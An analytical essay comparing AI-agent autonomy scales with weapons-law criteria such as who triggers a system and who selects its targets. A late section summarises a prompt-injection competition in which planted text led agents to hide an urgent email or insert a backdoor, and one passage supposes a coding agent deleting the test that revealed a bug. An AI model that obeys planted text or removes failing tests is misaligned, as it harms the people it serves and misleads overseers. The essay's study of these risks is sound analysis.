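*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and adapts the SAE levels to measure it. The "principal" in its scale is usually the person or group that directs the agent.

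| Level | SAE: who drives | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the AI system does alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver does everything | No autonomy: acts only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | One automated function assists the driver | Restricted: a single task, the rest under direct oversight |
| 2 | Several functions combine, driver stays engaged | Partial: a range of tasks, principal ready to take control |
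| 3 | Car drives under certain conditions, driver ready to take over | Intermediate: most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Car needs no driver under specific conditions | High: all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
| 5 | Car needs no driver under any conditions | Full: all tasks without oversight or control |

The analogy with cars is weakest in its use of the word "tasks". Driving consists of a fairly fixed set of tasks, such as steering and braking, so an engineer can list which ones the car performs. A general-purpose agent has no fixed set, so whether it performs "the majority" of tasks depends on what one counts.

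Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems on an autonomy scale from A.0 to A.5. ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools get A.3, and a Waymo self-driving car gets A.4. AlphaGo chooses every move in a game of Go by itself, but people have to start and end its games, deal with technical faults and make sure it follows tournament protocol.

They argue that oversight should increase with the level. Periodic review may be enough at A.1, while A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override the system. They do not regard A.5 as a goal, because the principal would lose control. They would accept it only if the system's effects were wholly contained, its aims robustly aligned and its capabilities significantly limited.

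### How far the scales disagree

Lassiter and Bent's September 2026 compendium sets the three scales beside a fourth from the OECD, whose four levels depend on what has to happen before an action goes ahead. At the lowest level, the system only recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. At the second, the system acts once a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts without any human involvement. The compendium's four scales therefore cover the agent's tasks, the AI's role, the user's role and the human's part in each action. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, add another measure, with levels that rise as users give less input and developers write less of the code.

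Converting one scale into another is guesswork. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, all of which had to have at least intermediate autonomy, A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The index equates A.3 with L2, but L3 looks closer because at that level the agent plans and executes most tasks and consults the user. Feng helped write the index, so unfamiliarity with the levels can hardly explain the mismatch.

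Researchers also disagree on whether the top level exists yet. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not in operation. But Feng and colleagues listed two L5 systems in 2025, and Staufer and colleagues found L5 agents in ordinary business software.

Mirsky's six-level scale partly runs in the opposite direction to Feng's. To reach Mirsky's L3, an agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. An agent that carries on regardless stays at L2, while on Feng's scale never handing over is a mark of L5. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's scale and places agents that send email, manage files and run commands on a computer at only L2.

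A land mine is a useful test of these scales, although nobody designed them for mines. Once laid, a mine needs no human involvement and lacks even an off switch, so by the human's role it belongs at L5 or beyond. Its range of tasks suggests A.1, because it performs only one, or A.5 if exploding counts as its whole job. The A.1 reading shows that grading by versatility risks giving a low level to simple devices that run unattended, and the mine treaties exist because of such devices.

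### Where the trigger appears

None of the four scales in the compendium ranks agents by who triggers them, though the idea appears in three. Morris's consultant acts only when a person invokes it, and Feng's L1 agent needs invocation or approval. Both schemes use this condition to mark a low level but not any higher one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not mention who starts a task in their definitions, but when they grade ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, they cite the need for a person to start things as a limit on each system's autonomy.

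Lassiter and Bent treat initiative as part of goal-directed behaviour, separate from autonomy. They reproduce, under the name "volition", Chiappetta and Mahari's scale of initiative, which runs from a system that acts only when prompted to one that sustains self-directed activity across contexts. An agent that acts when a stranger's email arrives does not fit well anywhere on this scale, because the owner has not prompted it at that moment and it has not taken the initiative either.

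In six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, an event such as a new email or a change in a database triggers the agent, which then works without any human involvement. They rate deployed agents of this kind between L3 and L5. The rating reflects the user's absence during the work and does not depend on who sent the email.

Feng defines the user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services, whether a person or another AI, which causes a further problem here. In the refund shop, the owner switched the agent on, but the customer with the broken lamp made the request. The owner is an approver or an observer if she counts as the user, but if the customer does, the scale measures the wrong relationship, since nobody expects him to supervise the shop's agent.

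A scale from chemistry comes closer to the weapons criteria. The 2025 review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* sets out levels for automated laboratories. At L1 a human selects and executes every action, and at L4 the system selects and executes experiments within a safe domain that people defined in advance. The levels cover who selects actions and within what limits, but not who triggers them.

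### One coding agent on two scales

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before every file change and command (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). In auto mode, it interrupts the user less often, and a separate classifier checks each step for potentially destructive actions, such as deleting many files at once. Developers can also skip the permission checks altogether, which Anthropic advises against outside isolated environments.

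The AI Agent Index's entry *Claude Code* gives the agent a range from L1 to L4 on Feng's scale. The low end reflects plan mode, where the agent resembles a simple chatbot. With automatic approval, it takes many steps alone and asks only for clarification. The default setting is harder to place, but L2 probably fits best, because the agent does much of the planning while the user checks each action and can edit the same files.

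Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave a grade of A.3 to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools because it could execute long sequences of actions without direct supervision. They have not graded Claude Code, but by the same reasoning it would get at least A.3 in every mode, since changing the approval setting doesn't change what the agent can do. One could argue for A.4 in auto mode, where it handles routine steps alone but may still need a person for risky ones.

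A single setting therefore moves the agent from L2 to L4 on Feng's scale but by at most one step on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Feng's scale is more useful to a programmer deciding how closely to watch the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's is more useful to someone who worries that the programmer will change the setting. The Chair's test in Geneva was similarly based on what a weapon can do, whichever mode its crew has chosen. Zheng and colleagues rate capability and permission separately, so they don't have to choose between them.

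Users' behaviour can also differ from the role the designers intended. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users let the agent work for long periods instead of approving each step, but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. These users are no longer approvers in the usual sense, but they intervene too often to be observers.

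### What the levels are good for

The best argument for these scales is that they help developers decide what to build and show users what the agent will require of them. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what they were supposed to do themselves. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go. A label stating that the agent will ask before each payment and otherwise work alone would clear up much of this confusion, even if experts disagreed about whether the agent was L3 or L4.

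The levels can also help reveal missing safeguards. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off switch at L5. Staufer and colleagues rate HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate office work, at L5 when events trigger them. Breeze is one of four products for which they found no documented way to stop the agent. A buyer who knew only that a product was rated L5 would know to ask about an off switch.

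*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) points out that role-based scales describe the levels but don't specify when an agent may move between them. Its scheme grades each skill separately. An agent moves up only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, and moves down automatically when quality drops.

### What the agent may affect

The user's role is a poor guide to what or whom an agent may affect. Breeze reaches L5 but works mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which limits its effects on outsiders. ChatGPT Agent is rated lower, at L2 to L4, but has a wider reach because it can act on websites across the internet. It can go as far as an online checkout, where it asks for approval.

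Feng and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator can run all day without supervision and still have little agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade an agent's impact, which they call "efficacy", separately from its autonomy, on a scale from E.0 to E.5. The grade depends on how much the agent can change and on whether its surroundings are simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that its outputs affect the world only through people. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools share the autonomy grade A.3, but AlphaGo's efficacy is E.1 and Claude's is E.3.

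The refund agent does not fit this scheme well. It moves real money without a human intermediary, so its environment is neither simulated nor mediated, but it does not act on physical objects either. An efficacy grade would not show whether a mistake costs the owner 50 euros or leaves a customer without his refund. If a company adopts only the autonomy level because one number is convenient, it loses even the partial information in the efficacy grade. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agent platforms, treats autonomy and human control as just one of six axes.

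Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, measure impact and oversight together. They read an agent's code instead of running it, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of harm during a test. Their pilot scored applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for creating agents, on two attributes for impact and three for oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
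|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Container that shields the host computer | Internet and host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No set end |
| Human in the loop | Agent always consults the user | Agent consults the user on when to stop | Agent never consults the user |
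| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Many scores depend on particular settings, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers rated ten applications: AutoGen Studio, Composio, Sibyl System, Dream Team, GraphRag_Ollama, AutoTx, Letta, h2oGPT, Langflow and GPT-Academic. Eight could run any code, seven had access to both the internet and the host computer, and seven never consulted a person. All ten kept some kind of log or display. Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so whoever sets the defaults has considerable influence.

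Two of the applications show why the human's role is not enough. GPT-Academic always consults its user, which would put it near the bottom of a role-based scale, but it can run any code, reach the host computer and keep running with no set end. AutoTx never consults anyone, but it can use only preset tools, runs in a protected environment and has a limited number of rounds. If GPT-Academic's user approves a harmful step without reading it, the damage could be much greater than anything AutoTx can do unsupervised.

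Even an accurate score for human oversight can mislead. Cihon and colleagues note an application may consult a person through one agent while several others work unsupervised in the background. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several searches. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

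The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They agreed most on orchestration (0.67) and the human in the loop, or how often the agent consults a person (0.65). They agreed least on actions, or what the agent can do (0.30), partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to assess. Raters also cannot tell from the code alone whose files or money an agent will have access to once someone installs it.

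## Whether "who triggers" and "who selects" can sort AI agents

The autonomy scales for AI agents hardly mention who triggers an agent, and they cover selection only indirectly. One way to find out whether the two weapons criteria would do better is to apply them to a few agents that plainly differ, and then check whether agents that end up together need similar precautions. Five will do:

- A bank's script freezes any account whose payments match a fraud pattern.
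- A support agent answers whoever writes to a company and may issue refunds.
- A coding agent has instructions to fix one named bug.
- A marketing agent searches a customer list and contacts everyone who meets a description.
- A research agent gets a broad question and sets its own subgoals.

The script is barely an AI agent, but it is the software most like a mine. Lassiter and Bent would call it reactive. Citing earlier work, they note that a purely reactive agent cannot adapt, because it can act only in situations that someone fully considered beforehand.

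### The five agents on both criteria

| Agent | Who triggers it | Whom it affects | Who selects what it acts on | Closest weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud script | Whoever makes a payment from the account | Account holder | Bank sets the pattern, script finds the accounts | Pressure mine |
| Support agent | Any customer who writes | Customer and company | Customer points to an order, agent decides whether it qualifies | None |
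| Coding agent | Developer | Developer's team and the software's users | Developer | Missile at a known radar |
| Marketing agent | Employee | People on the list | Employee describes a class, agent finds its members | Harpy |
| Research agent | Person who asks, then the agent's own results | Depends on its tools | Agent, including what to look for next | None |

No treaty or published scale classifies agents this way. The entries simply apply the weapons definitions to the five descriptions.

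Sorting by "who triggers" groups the fraud script with the support agent, since outsiders set both off, and puts the other three in a second group. The second group is odd because it includes both an agent that may work on one bug and an agent that decides for itself what to pursue. Sorting by "who selects" separates those two. It also groups the marketing agent with the fraud script, which makes sense because both can act on many people whom no employee has looked at.

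The two criteria vary independently. The marketing agent has the same kind of selection as the script but a different trigger, and it has the same trigger as the coding agent but a different kind of selection. An agent that files the next invoice from one named supplier has the remaining combination, because an outsider triggers it but the owner has already determined the object.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) describes a weapon that shows this independence. An ordinary mine explodes when someone tugs its tripwire. A more advanced mine might first determine whether a child or a tank caused the tug, then explode or not depending on the result. A bank could change its script in the same way, by having a language model read the account's history before any freeze. The customer's payment would still trigger the script, but the selection would be quite different.

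Crootof uses this example to separate automated weapons, which only react to triggers, from autonomous ones, which act on "conclusions derived from gathered information". She concedes that critics could, with some justification, call the line arbitrary. It is also a poor way to sort AI agents, because practically anything that runs on a language model draws conclusions from information. Four of the five agents would count as autonomous, and the label would not distinguish between them.

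### What an agent's settings reveal

A criterion is more useful if an auditor can apply it without watching the agent for weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes automations that a developer configures once and that run even when her laptop is closed. Anthropic now calls them scheduled tasks. She writes a prompt, chooses which code repositories and outside services the agent can reach, and picks one or more triggers. A task can start at set times, when other software calls it, or when something happens on GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and propose changes, known as pull requests.

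Other companies offer similar settings. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* distinguishes triggers that need a user's input from event triggers, such as a new file, a completed task or a set amount of time passing. The agent's author can narrow an event further, for example by specifying which database table must change. The six platforms on which Staufer and colleagues found event-triggered agents include Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Google's Gemini Enterprise and OpenAI's AgentKit. On all six, someone has to configure the trigger before the agent can run, so an inspector could ask for the trigger's settings.

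Even with these settings, an auditor can't always tell who triggers an agent. One of Anthropic's examples is a review task that runs every night, whenever a deployment script calls it, and on every new pull request, so "who triggers" has no single answer. A cautious auditor would classify the task by the trigger its owner controls least, which here is the pull request. But the setting specifies only the event, not who can cause it. Strangers can submit pull requests on a public repository but not on a private one, so the auditor also has to check who has access.

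Selection is less visible, but the type of trigger gives a clue to it. An event usually supplies the object, so an agent triggered by a new pull request reviews that pull request, much as a mine hits whoever steps on it. An agent on a timer has to find its own objects. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent goes through newly reported problems every weeknight, labels them and assigns each one to a team member. In another, the agent copies a change to a different branch of the code only after a maintainer has tagged that change, so one human act both triggers the agent and picks the object. The same product can therefore resemble a mine, a Harpy or a missile fired at a known radar, depending on a few settings.

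Cihon and colleagues rated agents from their code and acknowledge that this misses behaviour that appears only when an agent runs. This limitation affects selection more than triggering. An auditor can see from the settings that the marketing agent searches the customer list, but not which customers it will decide fit the description.

### A named object or a class

The strongest argument for borrowing from weapons law is that the September 2026 distinction between a specific target and a class applies to these agents as easily as it did to the refund agent. For example, the target is specific in "fix bug 4127" but a class in "contact every customer who seems unhappy."

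In 2015, Crootof had already used a civilian robot, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, to explain weapons. In one mode, the owner picks a dirty spot and the Roomba cleans it in a spiral. In the other, the Roomba uses its sensors to work out the size of the room and covers as much of the floor as it can. Crootof compares the first mode to a semi-autonomous weapon whose target a person has chosen, and the second to an autonomous weapon in a designated battlefield. The Roomba steers itself to clean the floor in both modes, so neither its technology nor its purpose accounts for the difference.

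Her definition also covers software weapons. She counts Stuxnet, the computer worm that apparently damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, as a weapon system made of code, and accepts that a target can itself be code. Extending the definition from weapons to office software is still a large step.

In one respect, the distinction works better for agents than for weapons, because the user's ignorance that worries the ICRC (2026) is easier to fix. The marketing employee can get a list of names from her agent before it contacts anyone, whereas a Harpy's crew cannot get a list of radars from the munition before launch. If the agent finds 300 people among 20,000 customers and she removes the twelve who do not belong, she has turned a class into a specific group in perhaps half an hour.

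This only works if the employee makes a real decision. Crootof requires an affirmative act from the operator, and a chance to veto does not count. She classes Israel's Iron Dome as semi-autonomous because it recommends a response to an incoming rocket and an operator has seconds to order the shot. She classes a defence system that fires unless someone stops it as autonomous. Similarly, an agent that waits for the employee to press "send" leaves the selection to the employee, while an agent that will send the messages in ten minutes unless the employee objects makes the selection itself. Crootof's test does not cover an employee who presses "send" without reading the list.

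The support agent fits the distinction less neatly. Its owner has described a class, valid complaints, but the agent does not search for them. Customers bring their own orders to it, and it accepts or rejects each one. The customer and the agent therefore share the selection. Weapons law has no counterpart to this arrangement, because people do not ask to be targeted.

### People who want to trigger the agent

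The mine treaties protect people from a device they never meant to set off, but most people who trigger a support agent want what it does. The treaties therefore seem a poor model.

The fraud script shows that the objection does not apply to all software. A woman who buys a train ticket on holiday may trigger a freeze on her own account without knowing that the script exists. Like a mine's victim, she sets off the thing that harms her, although she can call the bank to have the account restored. A customer's ordinary act also triggers the support agent, but with quite different consequences.

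One could repair the criterion by also asking whether the person knows she is triggering something and who is harmed if it goes wrong. This would separate the willing customer from the holidaymaker, and both from a third kind of person, who deliberately triggers the agent in a way that harms someone else, for instance by making a false complaint. Microsoft's documentation describes a less obvious case. Its event triggers can use only the login of the person who built the agent, so other users may be able to reach data or prompt actions on the builder's authority. A willing user may therefore cause harm that falls on the builder.

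The repair makes the criterion much less simple, because the two extra facts do not appear in the settings. "Victim-activated" therefore fails as a category for AI agents in general, but the objection does not undermine the narrower fact of who triggers an agent.

Even for weapons, the ICRC (2026) uses a criterion besides the trigger. Its proposed ban covers autonomous weapons that people set off, but also those whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". This would presumably include a weapon that searches for people who have not come near it. A rule for AI agents that covered only outsiders who set them off would miss the marketing agent, because the people it contacts have done nothing to set it off.

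### Agents that choose their own means

A missile aimed at a radar can attack it in only one way. A coding agent told to fix one bug may rewrite a function, replace a library that other programs also use, or delete the test that revealed the bug. The developer chose the bug, but the agent chooses how to fix it, and its method can do more damage than the bug.

Crootof rejected a version of this point for weapons. A 2013 Pentagon planning document called a system autonomous if it chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal that people have set. Crootof replied that independence in pursuing a goal has nothing to do with what the goal is, and gave the example of an aircraft that flies itself and emits decoy signals. She is right for a treaty about lethal force, where it matters whether someone may die without a person having picked the target. Her reason does not apply to the coding agent, because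 its goal is harmless and the main risk is in how it pursues that goal.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Jovana Davidovic (2026) examines how far this freedom might go in armies that use language-model agents to combine intelligence and manage battles. She imagines a commander who orders such an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent breaks the order down into subgoals, such as surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions. When a new radar track appears, the agent reorders the subgoals without anyone rewriting its task list. Earlier systems could raise an alarm when something crossed a perimeter, but someone had to anticipate and program each condition before deployment.

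She concludes that human judgment has little effect in the parts of the process where such agents work, and that armies cannot justifiably use them there. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have gone in using agents this way, so her argument concerns a likely design more than an observed failure. A person may decide on every strike and still depend on an agent that decided which evidence to gather and what to leave out. Naming that person as the one "who selects" is therefore reassuring but not very informative for sorting agents.

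Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a way to grade this freedom. Besides autonomy, they rate the complexity of the goals an agent can handle, from GC.0 to GC.5. At GC.1 an agent pursues a single goal fairly directly, at GC.3 it breaks a complex goal into subgoals, and at GC.5 it can also interpret vague objectives and generate its own goals without a set limit. The scale separates the research agent from the fraud script more clearly than either weapons criterion does. But it measures what an agent can do, so a coding agent that can handle subgoals keeps its grade even when it is fixing only one small bug.

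A defender of the weapons criteria could answer that the owner can limit an agent's means as well as its objects. According to Microsoft, an agent in Copilot Studio cannot invent a new action and must choose among those its author defined. If the marketing agent's only action is to send one approved letter, its freedom of means is close to a missile's. This answer works for agents with a short list of fixed tools, but not for agents that can write and run any code, like most of those that Cihon and colleagues rated, because no one can list in advance what they might do.

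### Many actions and no single strike

Weapons lawyers can ask who selected the target because the question refers to a particular strike. An AI agent fixing a bug might read forty files, edit three, run the tests twice and write a summary, and it is not obvious which of these steps corresponds to a strike.

It makes more sense to count only the steps that change something outside the agent's own workspace, particularly if they are hard to undo. The support agent then acts on an order when it issues the refund, and the marketing agent acts on a customer when it sends the message. If every file an agent opened counted, as every strike does for the ICRC, almost every agent would count as selecting.

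The usual workflow for coding agents often provides such a moment. Anthropic's scheduled tasks put their changes on separate branches, and in one example the agent investigates an alert from a monitoring system and opens a draft pull request for an engineer to review. The agent has made many small choices by then, but the live software changes only if someone accepts the draft.

This moment can disappear without anyone intending it. By default, a scheduled task can read from and write to every outside service its owner has connected to her account. Messages the agent posts appear under her name. An owner who thinks of the task as producing drafts may have overlooked that it can also write to her colleagues directly.

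The research agent is still a hard case. If it only reads and reports, it never acts on anything in this sense, and the question of who selects hardly arises. But while searching, it may type a confidential project name into a public search engine. Each search looks like mere reading, and the harm comes from what the searches reveal together. So the objection is weak for agents whose work ends in a payment, a message or a change to a program, but fairly strong for agents that mostly search.

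### No fixed target profile

Article 36 proposed using the target profile both to help define the weapons and as the thing that rules should apply to. A regulator can use a mine's target profile this way because a spring that reacts to 10 kg today will react to roughly 10 kg next week. A language model told to "contact customers who seem unhappy" has no such threshold. It interprets the phrase afresh for each customer, and a new version of the model may judge different customers to be unhappy under the same instruction from its owner.

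One of Davidovic's examples shows how little of the profile a person may have set. A commander tells an agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks it to work out which. The agent notices that three cameras picked up a trace of blue consistent with the hostage's clothing and gives a probable answer, though nobody had told it to look for blue. This flexibility is the reason to use such an agent, but it also means nobody could have reviewed the rule it used beforehand.

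One partial reply is that the owner can test the agent on old cases, for example by having it classify a thousand past customers and checking whom it would have contacted. This gives her an error rate instead of a profile. The error rate is arguably what she needs, but it may not hold for new customers or a new model.

She can also place a fixed filter in front of the model. Anthropic lets owners restrict which pull requests start a run by label, branch or title pattern. The pattern "hotfix" matches a title that is exactly "hotfix" but not "urgent hotfix". This filter is a target profile in the full sense, because it applies a fixed condition without interpreting anything. But it limits only which pull requests reach the model, and the model still interprets those that do.

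The precision of the description therefore matters at least as much as the fact that the agent does the searching. "Customers who have not ordered since January" is a class, and a database query would return the same names every time. "Customers who seem unhappy" is also a class, but two careful employees would disagree about who belongs in it. The distinction in the September text does not separate the two. A Harpy's target class is closer to the first, since a library of radar signals defines it. For AI agents, the criterion would have to distinguish classes whose members people can check from classes that depend only on how the model interprets a phrase.

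### Text that changes what an agent does

An AI agent is most like a mine when text it reads while working triggers an action. An agent that handles email, web pages or code reads text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions for it. If the agent follows them, a third party has triggered an action without the owner doing anything at that moment. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

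*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI organised with AI companies and British and American government institutes. Participants controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The manipulated assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and reports nothing unusual.

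The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded, against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Every model failed at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the 0.5% rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995^100) of succeeding at least once, if every attempt had the same independent chance.

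These rates do not show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to bring about, and real attackers rarely know so much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. The models also date from 2025. Ability and resistance were only weakly related, which matters more for sorting agents because an owner cannot assume that an agent that interprets her instructions better will also be harder to redirect.

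As with a mine, someone other than the operator sets the system off, and the operator may not learn of it until later. But a mine is set off by its victim, whereas the agent is set off by an attacker who plants the text, and the victim is the user or owner. A booby-trap may be a better comparison, with the agent as the passer-by. A stranger leaves something that looks harmless, the agent disturbs it by reading it, and this harms the person the agent works for.

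A more important difference is that someone who steps on a mine can only set it off, while someone who plants text can also change what the agent acts on and how, and so both triggers and selects. Dziemian and colleagues mention a coding agent that is supposed to fix a bug but instead inserts a hidden way into the program. This is the third of the five agents, which looked the safest on both criteria because the developer had triggered it and named what it should act on.

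So the settings show who is supposed to trigger an agent and select its objects, but they are accurate only as long as the agent follows them. Asking whose words can change what the agent does would be more informative. For the coding agent, that includes everyone who can leave a comment in a file it reads, and for the research agent, practically anyone with a website. The fraud script does better than either because a payment can trigger it but cannot give it new instructions.

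Anthropic tries to keep the trigger and the instructions separate. When other software starts a scheduled task, it can send text with the call. The model receives that text labeled as untrusted data and is not supposed to follow instructions in it unless the owner's saved prompt says to. The saved prompt sets the agent's task but does not count as live approval for particular actions during the run. In weapons terms, an owner who activates the agent has not consented to everything that follows. Microsoft's event triggers send information about the event and any added instructions in one message. The author can write different instructions for each event, but the message then mixes the author's words with text that may have come from outside.

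The model may not follow the label. The safeguard still addresses the right problem, because companies cannot stop strangers from emailing them, and a customer support agent that reads no outside text would be of little use.

### What Crootof's warning about analogies covers

By 2018 Crootof had become sceptical of analogies for autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof 2018) compares them to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals. She finds the animal the best match in many ways, because it acts independently and sometimes unpredictably, but international law has almost no rules on animals in combat.

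The choice of analogy can decide a legal question before anyone has examined it. An autonomous weapon cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones by itself. This is acceptable if we treat it like other weapons, since its users can choose a setting where the problem does not arise, but deploying it is unlawful if we treat it like a soldier, because soldiers must make the distinction themselves. Crootof observes that both supporters and opponents of a ban switch between the two comparisons as it suits them, and admits she has done so too.

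The owner of the support agent can likewise treat it as a tool and check its settings, or as an employee and ask whether it used good judgment. Applying the two weapons criteria means treating the agent as a tool. Crootof says that seeing an autonomous weapon merely as a weapon understates its capacity for independent action. The criteria have the same weakness when applied to AI agents, as the coding agent that deletes a test shows.

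However, she mainly objects to transferring whole bodies of law. She accepts analogies chosen for a stated reason and a particular question. A self-driving lorry can count as a vehicle when the question is whether speed limits apply, and as a driver or an employee when it has hit a car and someone has to pay. By that standard, one may use "who selects" to decide what an owner should check before starting an agent, but this doesn't determine who should compensate a customer afterwards.

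She also complains that analogies narrow the imagination. People who speak of driverless cars picture a car without a driver, and may not think of vehicles as parts of a connected road system. People who speak of autonomous weapons picture a single machine, but a network of sensors, vehicles and central computers could be more important, even if no component would count as an autonomous weapon by itself.

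This is a danger in the marketing example. A company could divide the work among three agents, so that one finds unhappy customers, another writes the messages and a third sends whatever it receives. Only the first agent would select customers, and only the third would contact them. An auditor who examined each agent separately might place both the first and the third in a low category, although the three together do what the original agent did. The criteria therefore have to apply to the whole chain, from the last human decision to the effect on the customer.

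### Changing one fact at a time

Changing one criterion at a time gives a fairer comparison. Suppose the marketing agent searches 20,000 customers for the 300 who fit the description and wrongly includes 1% of the other 19,700, so it contacts 197 people by mistake. If a timer rather than an employee starts the agent, a single run still contacts the same 197. If the employee replaces the description with a list of the 300 customers' names, the agent contacts none of those 197, whether an employee or a timer starts it.

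The two restrictions are more evenly matched for the support agent. If only staff can start it, strangers can no longer send it false complaints directly, but it can no longer serve its purpose of answering whoever writes. If customers can still start it but it may refund only orders that staff have listed as faulty, most false complaints fail and the service continues. Restricting selection therefore achieves nearly as much here as restricting the trigger, with less loss of service.

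"Who selects" is the better criterion if it has more than two values. The agents fall into three groups: those that act on objects people have named, those that search for members of a class people have described, and those that decide for themselves what to look for. The coding agent is in the first group, the fraud script and the marketing agent are in the second, and the research agent is in the third. The support agent fits best in the second because its owner has described a class of valid complaints, although customers do the searching. An owner would reasonably want to check the objects in the first group, the description and its error rate in the second, and the agent's tools in the third.

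"Who triggers" is easier to determine from an agent's settings than "who selects", but it is a poorer guide to risk. It puts the coding agent and the research agent in the same category, has no single answer when a task has several triggers, and stops being meaningful once an agent's own results prompt its next step. It is still worth recording as a separate warning, because an agent that outsiders can trigger may act when nobody is watching it.

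The "who selects" criterion fails when the description of the object is too vague for anyone to check, and when the danger comes from the means the agent uses. The coding agent remains a hard case. It gets the best possible result on both criteria because a developer starts it and names the one object it acts on, yet it may be able to run any code, and it reads files that other people have written.

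## Whether limits on time, area and number of actions carry over to agents

Scope limits offer some protection against an agent that does well on both weapons criteria and still causes damage, as the coding agent may. They restrict what a system can reach, for how long and how many times, regardless of why it acts. Governments in Geneva drafted such limits for autonomous weapons, and most of them have a plausible counterpart in software. The limit on the number of actions is relatively more important for agents, though, because most mines explode only once and an agent can act thousands of times.

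### From the December draft to the September report

Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states should take several measures to keep autonomous weapons under human judgement and control. A responsible chain of command should operate the weapon, and a human should assess the legal obligations. States should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, for instance through machine learning during the mission. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. It should operate within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

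The draft gives no figures for limits on time, area or number of actions. The 1996 mine protocol set deadlines of 30 and 120 days, whereas a government applying the draft could choose an hour or a month. The draft requires only that limits be tight enough for the people responsible to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. This standard is vague, but it rules out purely nominal limits.

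By July 2026 the list had become paragraph 36 of the draft report, without the restriction to military objects. In August the ICRC asked for a stricter version of that restriction, allowing only targets that are military by nature. This would also rule out targeting a civilian bus that soldiers are using temporarily.

In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty said that paragraph 36 still contained the chain of command; the limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements; the rule that only a human can change the target and mission parameters; and the ability to deactivate the weapon. She urged governments to keep all of these and to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

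At least part of the list seems to have survived the final week. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey expressed a reservation about mission parameters a few hours before the adoption and referred to paragraph 36(d). That reference makes sense only if the paragraph still contained a rule on mission parameters. The following week, the Chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the adopted report requires control and human judgement and includes "relevant measures", but he did not list them.

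It is less certain that the limits on duration, area and number of engagements kept the form they had on 1 September. Austria complained of deleted paragraphs, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. Docherty probably did not get her wording either, since Turkey spoke of "control and human judgment". Without "human" before it, "control" could arguably include control by other software.

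### Why the ICRC wants limits

The ICRC's main reason for these limits is that users of an autonomous weapon must judge every possible strike when they activate it. In its position paper, the ICRC adds that circumstances are more likely to change, and to change more, if the area is large, the operation is long or the situation is dynamic. For example, a user who correctly judges at noon that a road is empty may be wrong by evening.

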